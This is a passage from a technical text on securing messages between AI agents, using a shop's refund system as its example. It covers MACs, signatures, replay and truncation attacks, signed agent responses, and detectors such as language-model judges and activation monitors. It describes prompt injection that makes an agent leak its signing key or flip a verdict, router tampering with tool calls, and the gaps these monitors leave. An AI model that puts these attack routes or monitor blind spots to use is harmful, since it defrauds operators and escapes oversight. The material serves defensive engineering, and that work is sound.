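Portmann describes an efficient code that needs a key of about 410 bits for the first message, assuming a 1,000-byte message and a 128-bit tag. Each later message uses up 128 fresh bits of key. The shop's 10,000 refund messages a day would use about 160 kilobytes of key, compared with about 510 kilobytes if the endpoints picked a new key for each message.

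Portmann also found a small gap in the original security argument. The relay may learn whether the payments endpoint accepted an altered message, and every rejection rules out some possible hash functions. In the small example, each failed substitution excludes one value of a, so the relay would know a after at most 1,008 failures. However, Portmann proved that if the chance of a successful forgery is at most δ for one message, it is at most nδ over n messages, and that an optimal attack reaches this value. With 128-bit tags and a good hash function, a million messages would raise the chance to about 3 in 10<sup>33</sup>, the same as for a million guesses against HMAC.

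Few agent systems could use this guarantee in full, because both endpoints must secretly receive all that key material. If the shop sent it over a TLS connection, the tags would be only as secure as TLS, which rests on computational assumptions. Portmann's main application is quantum key distribution, in which two parties generate a steady supply of shared secret bits over a special optical link. In ordinary networks, engineers commonly use a cipher to generate the one-time pads from a short key, so the security of the tags depends on the cipher. Many TLS connections use tags of this kind.

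Lai and colleagues proved that Simmons's limit can be beaten if the attacker's copy of the signal is noisy enough compared with the receiver's. The whole key can then protect against both attacks at once, and the attacker's chance of success falls to 2<sup>−H(K)</sup>. This may help with radio links, but it doesn't help against a gateway, which receives a perfect copy of every message.

### Why a MAC convinces only the receiver

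Suppose an outside company runs the payments agent. It pays $900 on a claim and later produces an approval with a valid tag, but the shop insists that its review agent sent a denial. An auditor who gets the shared key can confirm that the tag is correct but cannot tell which side computed it, because the payments company has the key too. The tag is good evidence only to the company, which knew when the message arrived that it had not written the approval itself.

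A digital signature settles this dispute. The review endpoint signs with a private key that it does not share, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The payments company can verify the signature but could not have produced it. The auditor can conclude that someone signed this message with the review endpoint's private key, although the key might have been stolen.

If an orchestrator and five workers share one MAC key, any worker can send a message in another agent's name with a valid tag. To prevent this, the six agents could use a separate MAC key for each pair of agents, which requires 15 keys, or each have their own signing key, which requires six key pairs. Signatures are longer than MAC tags, though. An HMAC tag is usually 16 or 32 bytes, while a signature is 64 bytes with Ed25519, a common elliptic-curve scheme, and at least 2,420 bytes with the newer standard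 ML-DSA.

| Method | Who can check a message | Who could have made a valid tag | What its security rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMAC | Holders of the shared key | Any holder of the shared key | The keyed hash looks random to anyone without the key |
| Wegman-Carter tag with random pads | Holders of the shared key | Any holder of the shared key | Enough random, secret key material |
| Digital signature | Anyone with the public key | The holder of the private key | A mathematical problem is too hard to solve |

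No signature scheme can resist an attacker with unlimited computing power. The attacker can write any message, try every possible signature on it, and use the public key to recognize one that works. Limiting the number of attempts does not prevent this, because the attacker can check guesses without the receiver, whereas only the receiver can confirm a guess at an authentication code. Signatures therefore always rest on the assumption that some computation takes too long. They also require the receiver to have the right public key. If a relay can get the payments agent to accept the relay's own public key as the review agent's, it can sign any message as the review agent.

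### The lattice results of November 2026

The older signature schemes depend on the difficulty of factoring large numbers or of solving a similar problem on elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could solve both, so the US standards agency NIST published replacements in August 2024. According to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*, they include two signature standards: ML-DSA, which is based on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and SLH-DSA, which is based on hash functions. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the lattice-based standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes the schemes more efficient but might also give attackers something to exploit.

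On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of independent cryptographers, assessed it the same day. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time. For a fixed number of structured components, its running time grows roughly like n<sup>log n</sup>, where n is the size of each component. This growth is far slower than cryptographers had expected. But ML-DSA keeps n at 256 and becomes stronger by adding components, so the attack requires much more computation. Even for the smallest version of ML-DSA, CIRG estimates that the attack would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations, vastly more than the best attacks already known need.

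CIRG expects the attack to improve but does not know whether it will ever threaten the standards. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum schemes, which are designed to resist quantum computers, and building systems that can quickly switch between schemes. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic has less long-term confidence in structured lattices than before but still ranks ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

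HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature scheme that no production system depended on, has held up less well. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack from July that significantly weakens it.

The older signatures may be the more urgent concern. On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. They did not name the systems and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* adds that the discovery apparently includes a substantial advance in attacking at least one widely used public-key system without a quantum computer.

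In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the algorithms the NSA told organizations to look for that 256-bit elliptic curves, including those behind Ed25519, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. In *What do we do with keys?*, Garrett (2026) points out that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm from each family, so a missing algorithm is not necessarily insecure. Still, a shop that signs refund messages with Ed25519 has good reason to plan a replacement now. Valsorda recommends ML-DSA or, if that isn't possible yet, RSA with 3,072-bit keys or the larger elliptic curve P-384.

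None of these discoveries is an attack on HMAC, which uses no public key. The shop could still be exposed if its two endpoints agreed on their HMAC key over a connection protected only by a weak elliptic curve. An attacker who recorded that connection might later recover the key and compute valid tags for as long as the endpoints keep using it.

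## Using tags and signatures in agent systems

A valid tag shows that someone with the key tagged these exact bytes, but not when, for whom or in answer to which request. A relay that cannot forge messages can therefore still steal from the shop by delivering genuine ones at the wrong time or to the wrong place. To prevent this, the review endpoint adds a few fields to each message before it computes the tag, and the payments endpoint checks those fields as well as the tag.

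### What to check besides the tag

The table lists five such fields and, for each, an attack on the refund system that works if the payments endpoint ignores that field. Every message in these attacks is genuine and has a valid tag.

| Field | What the relay can do if nobody checks it |
|---|---|
| Intended recipient | The shop has one payments agent for card refunds and another for store credit. The relay delivers the same approval to both, and the customer gets $160 instead of $80. |
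| Task | The tag covers the verdict and the amount, but the claim number travels in a separate header. The relay swaps the headers of an approval and a denial, so claim 4417 gets the approval. |
| Time | The relay holds back the last approval on a Friday. The customer complains, and the card company refunds the $80. The relay then delivers the approval, and the shop pays again. |
| Sequence number | The review agent approves claim 4417 by mistake and sends a denial a minute later. The relay delivers the denial first, so the approval looks like the final decision. |
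| One-time value | The review endpoint restarts and begins counting from 1 again. The relay delivers that morning's approval a second time, when its number comes up. |

The one-time value, or nonce, is a long random number that the sender uses only once. A receiver can reject most repeated messages by accepting only rising sequence numbers. The nonce also helps the receiver detect repeats after a restart, and in systems where legitimate messages arrive out of order.

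The payments endpoint has to store the nonces it has accepted, but the time field lets it delete those from messages past the age limit. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) combines the nonce and time checks for signed records in which a person allows a halted agent to continue. The verifier rejects any record that is too old or whose random identifier it has already accepted. In the refund system, a message may wait in the queue for a few days, so a ten-minute limit would reject legitimate messages. With a one-week limit and 10,000 messages a day, the endpoint has to store 70,000 nonces, or about a megabyte.

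That memory has to survive a restart, and every copy of the payments endpoint has to share it. Some recent designs make this harder. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, changed in July 2026 so that any request can go to any copy of a server without shared storage (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If the copies don't share a record of used nonces, a relay can deliver one approval to two of them, and the nonce will appear unused to both.

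In the same version of MCP, a server that needs more information to finish a request can pack its unfinished work into a string and send it to the client instead of storing it. The client returns the string with the missing information. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) requires the server to protect this string with HMAC or authenticated encryption if a change to it could affect permissions, access to data or business decisions. The server should also include the user's identity, a short expiry time and an identifier of the original request, and check all of them when the string comes back. The specification warns that these measures do not guarantee single use. A copy of a valid string is identical to the original, so a server that must accept it only once has to keep a record.

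As a backup, the shop can have its payment tool store the claim number with each payment and refuse to pay a claim twice, so a replayed approval does not trigger a second payment. Engineers call an operation idempotent if repeating it changes nothing. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) warns that MCP does not enforce idempotency and that developers may overlook it.

### Missing messages and the end of a sequence

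If messages 41 and 43 arrive without 42, the payments endpoint detects the gap and can hold back automatic refunds until it finds the cause. The relay can't hide the gap by renumbering message 43, because the tag covers the number.

But if the relay removes message 42 and everything after it, the payments endpoint receives no later number that would show a gap, so it can't tell the deletion from an afternoon without claims. A closing message with the day's total helps only if the endpoint expects it at a fixed time and raises an alarm if it doesn't arrive, since the relay can remove that message too. Stored history has the same weakness, because an intruder who deletes the last ten records leaves a shorter history with no gaps.

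A hash-chained log with retained checkpoints limits how much an attacker can cut off. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, use such a log for the memory of agents that run unattended. Each entry e<sub>j</sub> gets a tag that also depends on the tag before it:

h<sub>j</sub> = HMAC<sub>k</sub>( ⟨j⟩ ‖ ⟨e<sub>j</sub>⟩ ‖ h<sub>j−1</sub> )

Here k is the secret key, h<sub>0</sub> is a fixed starting value, and the angle brackets stand for an encoding that makes clear where each part ends. At regular intervals the writer issues a checkpoint containing the current length n and the tag h<sub>n</sub>.

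**Lemma.** Suppose the writer uses k for only one log and never rewrites an entry, and the attacker does not have k. Then, unless the attacker forges an HMAC tag, every log that passes verification is either the genuine log or a prefix of it. A verifier that has kept the checkpoint (n, h<sub>n</sub>) accepts only logs that contain at least the first n genuine entries.

To prove this, suppose a changed log passes, and let j be the first position at which it differs from the genuine log. The changed log then has a valid tag for an input that starts with j. The writer has tagged at most one such input, the genuine one, so the attacker must have forged the tag. Without a forgery, the attacker can only cut entries off the end. The verifier knows n, so it notices if fewer than n entries remain.

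Separate tags on numbered entries would be enough for this proof. The chain helps when the assumption about rewriting fails. Suppose the shop restores the log from a backup and the review endpoint then writes a different entry 42. Both versions have valid tags, so without the chain an intruder could combine entries from the two histories. The chain prevents this because h<sub>n</sub> matches only one history.

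The verifier has to keep the checkpoint out of the intruder's reach. Wu, Jia and colleagues protect each checkpoint with a key, so nobody can edit one. However, an intruder who restores last week's whole database also restores its genuine checkpoint, and the two match. A verifier that has kept the latest checkpoint elsewhere will notice that the log has become shorter.

Entries written since the last checkpoint remain exposed. With hourly checkpoints and 10,000 messages spread evenly over the day, that is about 200 messages on average and just over 400 right before the next checkpoint. Checkpoints also work for messages in transit. If the review endpoint sends one every hour, the payments endpoint can use it to detect missing messages. If the relay removes the checkpoint itself, the payments endpoint notices within the hour.

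### One message, many byte sequences

Agents usually send structured messages as JSON, a text format of named fields, and JSON allows many spellings of the same content:

`{"claim":4417,"verdict":"DENY","amount":80}`

`{"amount": 80.0, "claim": 4417, "verdict": "DENY"}`

A gateway can legitimately read the first line and write the second. Because the bytes differ, a tag computed on the first line fails on the second, and the payments endpoint rejects a message that nobody tampered with.

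Canonicalization solves this by turning both spellings into the same sequence of bytes. The most common method for JSON is the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS). Fernandez describes it as sorting the field names, removing unnecessary spaces and writing every number in a single way. Both lines above become `{"amount":80,"claim":4417,"verdict":"DENY"}`. The review endpoint computes the tag over this form, and the payments endpoint converts the message it receives to canonical form before checking the tag.

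JCS does not specify which fields a message should have. If the review endpoint writes an empty `"note":""` and the gateway drops empty fields, the canonical forms differ and the check fails. *JCS Canonicalisation Discipline for Agentic-Payment Receipts* (Hopley, 2026) therefore adds rules that programs apply to a payment receipt before running JCS.

Canonicalization can also discard too much. If it dropped the explanation, a relay could rewrite the explanation and the tag would still be valid. The payments agent also has to act on the version it checked. A relay could add a second verdict field, so that the message contains both DENY and APPROVE. A checker that keeps only the DENY would find the tag valid, but payment code that reads the original text might use the APPROVE.

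Another option is to wrap the message in an envelope that the relay forwards without opening. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) proposes signed envelopes in CBOR, a compact binary format, for messages that cross several intermediaries. Envelopes work well with a queue, which only has to store the message, but less well with an LLM router, because some routers translate responses from one provider's format into another's.

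### Signing what the agent will execute

In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed sign-c, a scheme for responses that reach an agent through such a router. They first measured what a dishonest router could do on a benchmark of programming problems. Of the tampered solutions that passed their public tests, 99.7 percent contained a security weakness the router had introduced.

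sign-c adds a gateway on the provider's side, in front of the model, and a small local program called a shim, which sits between the agent and the router. For each response, the gateway signs

b = ⟨ s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c)) ⟩

- s identifies the session and t the turn within it, which prevents the router from replaying an earlier response.
- q is the request the model received, which ties the response to its task.
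- c is the part of the response that the agent will execute.
- κ is the canonicalization and H a hash function. For a response, κ keeps the tool calls in order, each with its identifier, name and arguments, and the reason why the model stopped writing. It leaves out the surrounding prose and the usage figures.

A single exchange then runs as follows.

1. The shim signs the agent's request and sends it through the router. The gateway checks the signature before the model sees the request.
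2. The model answers. The gateway computes b, signs it and attaches the signature to the response.
3. The router forwards the response, perhaps with its fields in a different order.
4. The shim checks the signature and computes b again for the exchange, using the tool calls that arrived. If the two versions of b match, it passes the response to the agent. Otherwise it discards the response and reports whether the router rewrote a tool call, altered the request or replayed a turn.

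Luo and colleagues used 439 pairs of original and altered responses to test which parts of a response to sign. A signature that did not cover the tool calls detected none of the tampering. A signature over the raw bytes rejected honest responses when the router reordered a field, and one that included the prose rejected every reformatted response. Only a signature over the tool calls and the stop reason detected all the tampering without rejecting any honest responses.

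A router could also remove the signature so that the response appears to come from a provider that doesn't sign. To prevent this, the shim stores a list of the routes that must have signatures, with the key for each, and treats a missing signature on such a route as a failure. The shim can fetch the list directly from the provider over TLS. Where all traffic has to pass through the router, the list comes with the shim's signed installation file. The router can then only forward the genuine response or block it, and the user will notice if it is blocked. This protection fails if the router's operator also supplies the shim.

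In the tests, sign-c rejected all 411 altered responses, 353 from the programming benchmark and 58 from bug fixes to Django, a widely used web framework. It rejected none of the 694 untouched responses to other agent tasks. It added 2.97 milliseconds, or 0.0167 percent, to a median response time of 17.8 seconds.

The tests found no false rejections in 694 responses, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 percent. They covered only reordered fields and changed spacing in one router program, new-api. They did not include responses that a router reassembles from a stream or translates between providers, where legitimate changes are larger.

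Leaving the prose unsigned is reasonable for a coding agent, which acts on tool calls. It would be risky in the refund system, where the payments agent's model also reads the explanation, so the shop should sign the explanation too. This is practical if the shop's gateway only rearranges fields, because JCS preserves the text inside a field exactly.

sign-c also needs the provider's cooperation, and Luo and colleagues write that providers attach nothing to their responses that an agent could verify. They suggest that a provider could put the signature in one additional response header, which older software would ignore.

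### Keeping keys away from the model

The signing key belongs in the program around the language model, where the model cannot read it. A model may repeat anything in its input. If the input included the key, a hidden instruction in a claimant's letter could make the review agent print the key in its explanation, and anyone who read that explanation could then use the key to forge messages from the review agent.

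*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) describes a design in which the surrounding program holds the key and also fills in every signed field, including the time, the nonce and the hash of the output. In the refund system, the program would take the claim number from its own record of which claim it gave to the model. A hidden instruction might still turn a denial into an approval, but it could not relabel the verdict on claim 4417 as the verdict on another claim.

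An intruder who takes over the whole machine can read a key stored there. A key management service prevents this by keeping the key on separate hardware and returning only signatures. The intruder can still request signatures while it controls the machine, but it cannot copy the key for later use. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages* recommends such a service, with separate keys for groups of agents that trust each other to different degrees, so that one stolen key exposes only one group. It also recommends alarms for unusual use, such as a sudden rise in signatures or a signing request from an agent that should only verify.

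For this to work, the payments endpoint needs the review endpoint's genuine public key. Liu and Yu use a registry that only an administrator can add to, because an attacker that could register itself would look like any other agent. Budzyn and colleagues use SPIFFE, a standard for giving programs identities. A SPIFFE server issues each agent a short-lived certificate that links the agent's key to its name and renews automatically.

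Short certificate lifetimes simplify revocation. When the shop revokes a stolen identity, the server stops renewing its certificate, and the thief can use the current one only until it expires, which takes at most an hour if certificates last an hour. Budzyn and colleagues note that immediate revocation requires every receiver to look up the identity's status each time it checks a certificate.

Replacing a key also affects messages already on their way. A verdict may spend three days in the queue, so the payments endpoint has to accept the old key for at least that long after the review endpoint switches to a new one. Each message therefore needs to identify the key used to sign it. Liu and Yu's messages include a key identifier, and their verifier can revoke the key, but their prototype has no procedure for rotating keys or sending revocations to other verifiers.

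Signatures from before a theft are harder to handle. Fernandez's verifier still accepts signatures dated before the revocation and rejects later ones, but a thief with a copied key can write any date into a message. The shop therefore needs evidence of the date that does not depend on the stolen key. A log checkpoint saved before the theft can provide it, because every message the checkpoint covers already existed when it was made.

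### What signing costs

Liu and Yu compared two ways of signing records of tasks that agents delegate to each other across company boundaries. In the first, only the agent that takes on a task signs the record, which names the agent that delegated it. A thief with the signer's key can therefore claim that any other agent delegated the task. In the second, the delegating agent also has to sign. In a test with only the stolen key, the single-signature design accepted a false claim and the two-signature design rejected it.

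Each design ran 30 tasks on one laptop, with a real language model and a tool call in each task. A task took 770.8 milliseconds on average without signatures and 813.1 with two signatures per delegation, which is 42.3 milliseconds (5.5 percent) more. The single-signature design took longer still, 826.2 milliseconds, although it does less work. This suggests that some of the difference is chance variation in how long the model took to write. Creating and checking the two-signature evidence accounted for about 28 of the 42 milliseconds.

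| Measurement | Added time | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| sign-c, one model response (Luo and colleagues) | 2.97 ms | 17.8 s for the response |
| Two-signature delegation, one laptop (Liu and Yu) | 42.3 ms | 771 ms for the task |
| Two-signature delegation, three cloud servers (Liu and Yu) | 3.7 ms to create, 5.0 ms to check | No model involved |
| Signing one agent's output, no model running (Liu and Yu) | 0.17 ms | No model involved |

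The two percentages differ so much partly because the tasks had different lengths. On a 771-millisecond task, sign-c's 2.97 milliseconds would be about 0.4 percent. Liu and Yu's figures all exclude the delay of a key management service, which adds a network request for each signature.

Another drawback of the two-signature design is that the delegating agent has to be online to sign. If it refuses or does not answer in time, the delegation fails.

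sign-c uses Ed25519 by default, and Liu and Yu use it too. A large quantum computer could break that scheme, and Valsorda recommends ML-DSA instead or, failing that, a scheme such as RSA. Luo and colleagues measured 57 microseconds for an Ed25519 signature and found RSA with 3,072-bit keys 56 times slower, or about 3 milliseconds. The main drawback of ML-DSA is the size of its signatures, which take up to 4,627 bytes. At 10,000 messages a day, the shop would send at most about 46 extra megabytes daily. The added data would matter more for drones and small sensors on slow radio links. However, Budzyn and colleagues note that checking an ML-DSA signature is faster than checking one from ECDSA, an older elliptic-curve scheme.

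### What A2A and MCP sign today

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a common standard for messages between agents from different developers. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file with its address, its abilities and the login methods it accepts. Version 1.0 specifies exactly how to sign this card, using JCS and a standard signature format (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). A client that verifies the card can detect if a relay has replaced the review agent's address with its own.

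Signing and verifying are both optional, however. *Card Signing*, from the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, describes them as independent settings, so a server may sign a card that no client checks. Ghumare adds that a valid signature does not show whether the organization behind the key is trustworthy.

As of November 2026, A2A had no integrity field for messages. A message in Ghumare's examples contains a role, an identifier and the content. In Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's data types, the signature type applies to agent cards. A relay in front of the payments agent could therefore change every verdict without altering a signed card.

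The 28 July specification was still MCP's newest in late November, according to Model Context Protocol's *21 posts tagged mcp* (2026). The tool call in Model Context Protocol's announcement has a method, a tool name and arguments, but no tag or signature. The protected string for unfinished requests is an exception, but it only lets the server check its own data when the client returns it. The tag does not cover the client's new answers, so a relay could change those.

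Two proposals from August 2026 would fill the gap. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) wraps each MCP message in a signed envelope with replay protection, without changing the protocol. *End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging* (Chapman, 2026) argues that existing agent protocols secure each connection and identify the caller, but leave no evidence that would prevent a party from later denying what it asserted. Both are individual drafts that expire in February 2027 and have no official standing.

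Until a standard exists, developers have to add signatures themselves. HTTP Message Signatures can cover an A2A or MCP message sent over the web, but Luo and colleagues point out that these signatures fail when a relay rewrites the JSON of a tool call. AWS considers an authenticated TLS connection usually sufficient for agents that communicate directly within one trusted group. It recommends adding a signature to each A2A message when messages cross into another group, contain sensitive data or pass through intermediaries such as queues.

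## How statistical detectors judge messages and how well they do

A2A messages to the payments agent are unsigned unless the developers have added signatures. A statistical detector can still examine an unsigned message, because the detector needs only a record of earlier messages and a way to measure how unusual the new one is.

### A score, a threshold and two kinds of error

The detector starts from a model P, a probability distribution over the messages that the sender normally writes. The shop could estimate P from last month's verdicts. For each new message m, the detector computes a score, such as −log P(m), which is high when m is unlikely. It flags m if the score exceeds a threshold t.

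The detector makes an error when it flags an untouched message or passes an altered one. If altered messages follow a distribution Q, the two rates that describe it are

false-positive rate α = P(score > t) and detection rate D = Q(score > t).

Raising t lowers both. Suppose the refund messages fall into five kinds, and a relay alters some of them to get refunds approved:

| Kind of message | Share of untouched messages (P) | Share of altered messages (Q) | Q/P |
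|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, up to $500 | 38% | 0% | 0 |
| Denial, above $500 | 1% | 0% | 0 |
| Approval, up to $100 | 50% | 20% | 0.4 |
| Approval, $101 to $500 | 9% | 40% | 4.4 |
| Approval, above $500 | 2% | 40% | 20 |

In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved which test is best when both distributions are known.

By the **Neyman-Pearson lemma**, no test with a false-positive rate of at most α has a higher detection rate than the test that flags a message m when Q(m)/P(m) > c. Here P(m) and Q(m) are the probabilities of m without and with tampering, and c is set so that the false-positive rate equals α. If no value of c gives exactly α, the test also flags a random share of the messages whose ratio is exactly c.

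In the proof, α is the highest false-alarm rate allowed. Flagging a kind of message m adds P(m) to the false-alarm rate and Q(m) to the detection rate, so Q(m)/P(m) measures how much detection each unit of false alarms adds. Flagging the kinds with the highest ratios first, until the false-alarm rate reaches α, therefore gives the most detections. If α is 2 percent, the shop should flag approvals above $500, which catches 40 percent of the altered messages. If α is 11 percent, it can flag all approvals above $100 and catch 80 percent.

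The shop can't run this test because it doesn't know Q, which the attacker chooses. A detector that knows only P has to flag the rarest messages. With a 2 percent budget, it would start with denials above $500, which this relay never produces. The remaining 1 percent would cover only half of the approvals above $500, so the detection rate would be 20 percent instead of 40.

P is uncertain too. Counting five kinds of message is easy, but the explanation in a refund message could be any of an enormous number of texts, nearly all of which the shop has never seen. Detectors therefore reduce each message to one or a few numbers, and they miss any change that doesn't affect those numbers. P also changes when the shop switches to a new model or starts selling a new product. Even a perfect estimate of P would not help against an attacker who can make Q equal to P.

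### Setting the threshold

The shop can set a threshold without knowing Q. It computes the scores of n untouched messages and compares each new score with them:

p = (1 + number of these scores at least as high as the new one) / (1 + n)

Statisticians call this a conformal p-value. If the new message is also untouched and comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. Flagging messages with p ≤ α then gives a false-positive rate of at most α. For example, if 9 of 999 stored scores are at least as high as the new one, p is 10/1,000, or 1 percent.

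*MADE* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to vehicles that share processed sensor data. A vehicle checks each neighbor with two tests. The first compares the objects that the vehicle recognizes with and without the neighbor's data. The second measures the error of a neural network trained to reproduce the difference that an honest neighbor's data makes. The vehicle rejects the neighbor if either test's p-value is at most 2.5 percent or both are at most 5 percent.

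The target false-positive rate was 5 percent, but the measured rate in simulated traffic was between 5.5 and 7.6 percent. This is probably because the calibration scenes had two or three vehicles and the test scenes had four, so the untouched data came from slightly different distributions. The detector caught 59 percent of the malicious vehicles that made the smallest changes and about 95 percent of the others.

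### When altered messages are rare

Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of altered messages and flags 1 percent of untouched ones. It examines a million messages, 100 of which a relay has altered.

| | Altered | Untouched | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Passed | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If π is the share of messages that someone has altered, the share of alarms that are real is

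πD / (πD + (1 − π)α).

At three minutes per alarm, the shop's staff would spend about five hours a day on false alarms to find one altered message.

A better detection rate would hardly help, since catching all 100 altered messages would add only five real alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095 percent, or one untouched message in 10,500. With n untouched messages for calibration, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(1 + n), so the shop would need at least 10,500 of them to set such a threshold.

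### Language-model judges

The easiest detector to set up is a second language model that classifies each message by whether it looks legitimate. This doesn't require estimating P, because the judge relies on its training and instructions to recognize normal messages. But there may be no numerical threshold to adjust, in which case an operator who gets too many false alarms has to reword the instructions and measure again.

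In October 2026 Lun and colleagues tested such a judge as a baseline for their own multi-route defense. Their attacker changed answers to multiple-choice questions and inserted a malicious function into programs. Without a defense, the attack succeeded on every programming task in AutoGen. In Camel, it succeeded on 27.5 percent of the tasks in one programming benchmark and 37 percent in another. With the judge, the attack's average success rate over four arrangements of the agents fell to between 0 and 0.4 percent.

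In AutoGen the judge achieved this without blocking any benign outputs, but in Camel it blocked 10.2 percent of benign outputs on the multiple-choice questions and 40.9 and 44.2 percent on the two programming benchmarks. A judge that blocked every message would also reduce attack success to zero, and Lun and colleagues attribute part of the low attack success to overblocking. Because the false-positive rate differs so much between frameworks, an organization can't rely on a rate measured on another organization's agents.

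In a separate deployment test with a third framework, MetaGPT, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system with the judge used 35 times as many tokens as the undefended one, and the judge only partly stopped the attack.

By contrast, in experiments that Yan and colleagues published in August 2025, a language-model judge passed most of the altered messages.

### Attention and activations

A language model can also estimate P more directly. It assigns a probability to each next token, so it can compute how likely a whole message is in its context. Researchers call this score perplexity. The score can miss false statements because they can be just as fluent as true ones. For example, "The receipt matches the product" is at least as likely as "the receipt belongs to a different product".

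*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compares perplexity, a language-model judge and the paper's own detector, A-Trust, on four attacks. One attack, Agent-in-the-Middle, alters messages in transit. The others corrupt an agent or introduce errors into its output. Perplexity caught 43 to 65 percent of the malicious messages and wrongly flagged 2 to 6 percent of clean ones. The judge caught 50 to 68 percent of the malicious messages and wrongly flagged 4 to 10 percent of clean ones.

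A-Trust examines attention inside the language model that processes the message. Attention is the mechanism that weighs how much each earlier token should affect the next one, and the model runs many copies of it, called heads, in parallel.

1. A separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, processes the message together with the task and the earlier messages.
2. A-Trust records how strongly each head attends from the last token to the tokens of the message. It averages these weights over the tokens and over the model's 32 layers, which leaves 32 numbers, one per head position.
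3. Six small statistical models convert these numbers into probabilities that the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written.
4. A-Trust flags the message if any of the six probabilities exceeds its threshold. When the probability that a message is false falls in an uncertain range, another model with access to web search checks the facts.

The six models learned from more than 20,000 example messages, in which each bad message had exactly one of the six faults. In the terms of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, these examples stand in for the unknown Q, so an altered message with none of the six faults may pass. For example, a message changed from DENY to APPROVE, with an explanation to match, would be clear, relevant and well written, and a web search can't establish what the receipt for claim 4417 shows.

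A-Trust caught 77 to 90 percent of the malicious messages and flagged 7 to 10 percent of the clean ones. The figure for clean messages covers only tasks that the agents solved correctly, so the rate over all untouched messages could be higher. A-Trust reduced the success rate of the Agent-in-the-Middle attack from 73–95 percent to 14–25 percent. On tasks without an attack, the error rate rose by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points.

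The thresholds partly explain the false alarms. He and colleagues chose them to maximize a formula that simplifies to 2(D − α), which treats one percentage point of detection as worth one percentage point of false alarms. If 100 messages in a million are altered, that means accepting almost 10,000 extra false alarms to catch one more altered message. Higher thresholds would reduce false alarms but catch fewer altered messages.

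A-Trust can also be used to judge agents instead of single messages. In one test, the system removed any agent that had more than 80 percent of its messages flagged over the last 20 queries. It removed every malicious agent and no honest ones, because an honest agent would almost never collect so many false alarms. But this rule only works against an attacker who alters most messages. A relay that changes one refund in 10,000 would never reach the 80 percent limit. If a relay did alter most of the review agent's messages, the shop would remove the honest review agent, because the messages carry its name, and the relay would stay in place.

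Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, describe AcMAS, which examines the agents themselves. As a model writes a response, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. AcMAS takes the final layer's activations at the last token, treats them as a direction in space, and compares this direction with the average from normal runs:

δ = 1 − ⟨h/‖h‖, μ⟩

Here h is the list of activations, ‖h‖ is its length as a vector, μ is the average of the normalized lists from normal runs, and the brackets stand for the inner product. A response similar to the normal ones gives a small δ, and AcMAS flags the agent if δ exceeds 0.12. About 50 normal runs are enough to estimate μ well.

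Xu and colleagues tested AcMAS on hidden instructions, misleading tool results and false entries in an agent's memory. It caught 92 to 95 percent of the compromised agents and flagged 4 to 7 percent of the others. At a threshold of 0.08, the false-positive rate rose to 12 percent, and at 0.16, AcMAS missed 15 percent of the compromised agents.

An older kind of detector models the pattern of messages among agents as a graph. It flagged 20 to 26 percent of honest agents when all agents worked in fixed rounds, and 45 to 50 percent when each agent worked at its own pace, as the two agents in the refund system do. AcMAS avoids this problem because it judges each agent separately, and it adds only about 3 milliseconds per response.

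AcMAS needs access to a model's activations, so it works with open-weight models but not with one that the shop rents through an API. It also performs worse on a new kind of task until someone adds 50 to 100 normal runs from that task to the average.

### Models of event sequences

When a relay removes a message, a detector has no text to judge, but it can still detect that an expected event is missing. Pathak and Jain built such a detector in April 2026 for a system in which agents report each step of their work.

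Suppose each refund claim normally produces four events: opened, receipt checked, verdict sent, payment decided. After a claim is opened, the next event is a receipt check in 98 percent of cases and a verdict in 2 percent, because some claims need no receipt. After a check, a verdict follows in 99 percent of cases. The sequence from opening to check to verdict therefore has a probability of 0.98 × 0.99, or about 97 percent. If a relay deletes the report of the check, the sequence goes directly from opening to verdict, which has a probability of 2 percent.

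Pathak and Jain used a hidden Markov model, which extends this idea to cases where the detector can't directly see which phase an agent is in. The model has a probability for each move between phases and for each type of event in each phase. An algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the phase sequences that could have produced the observed events. The detector raises an alarm if the total is too low.

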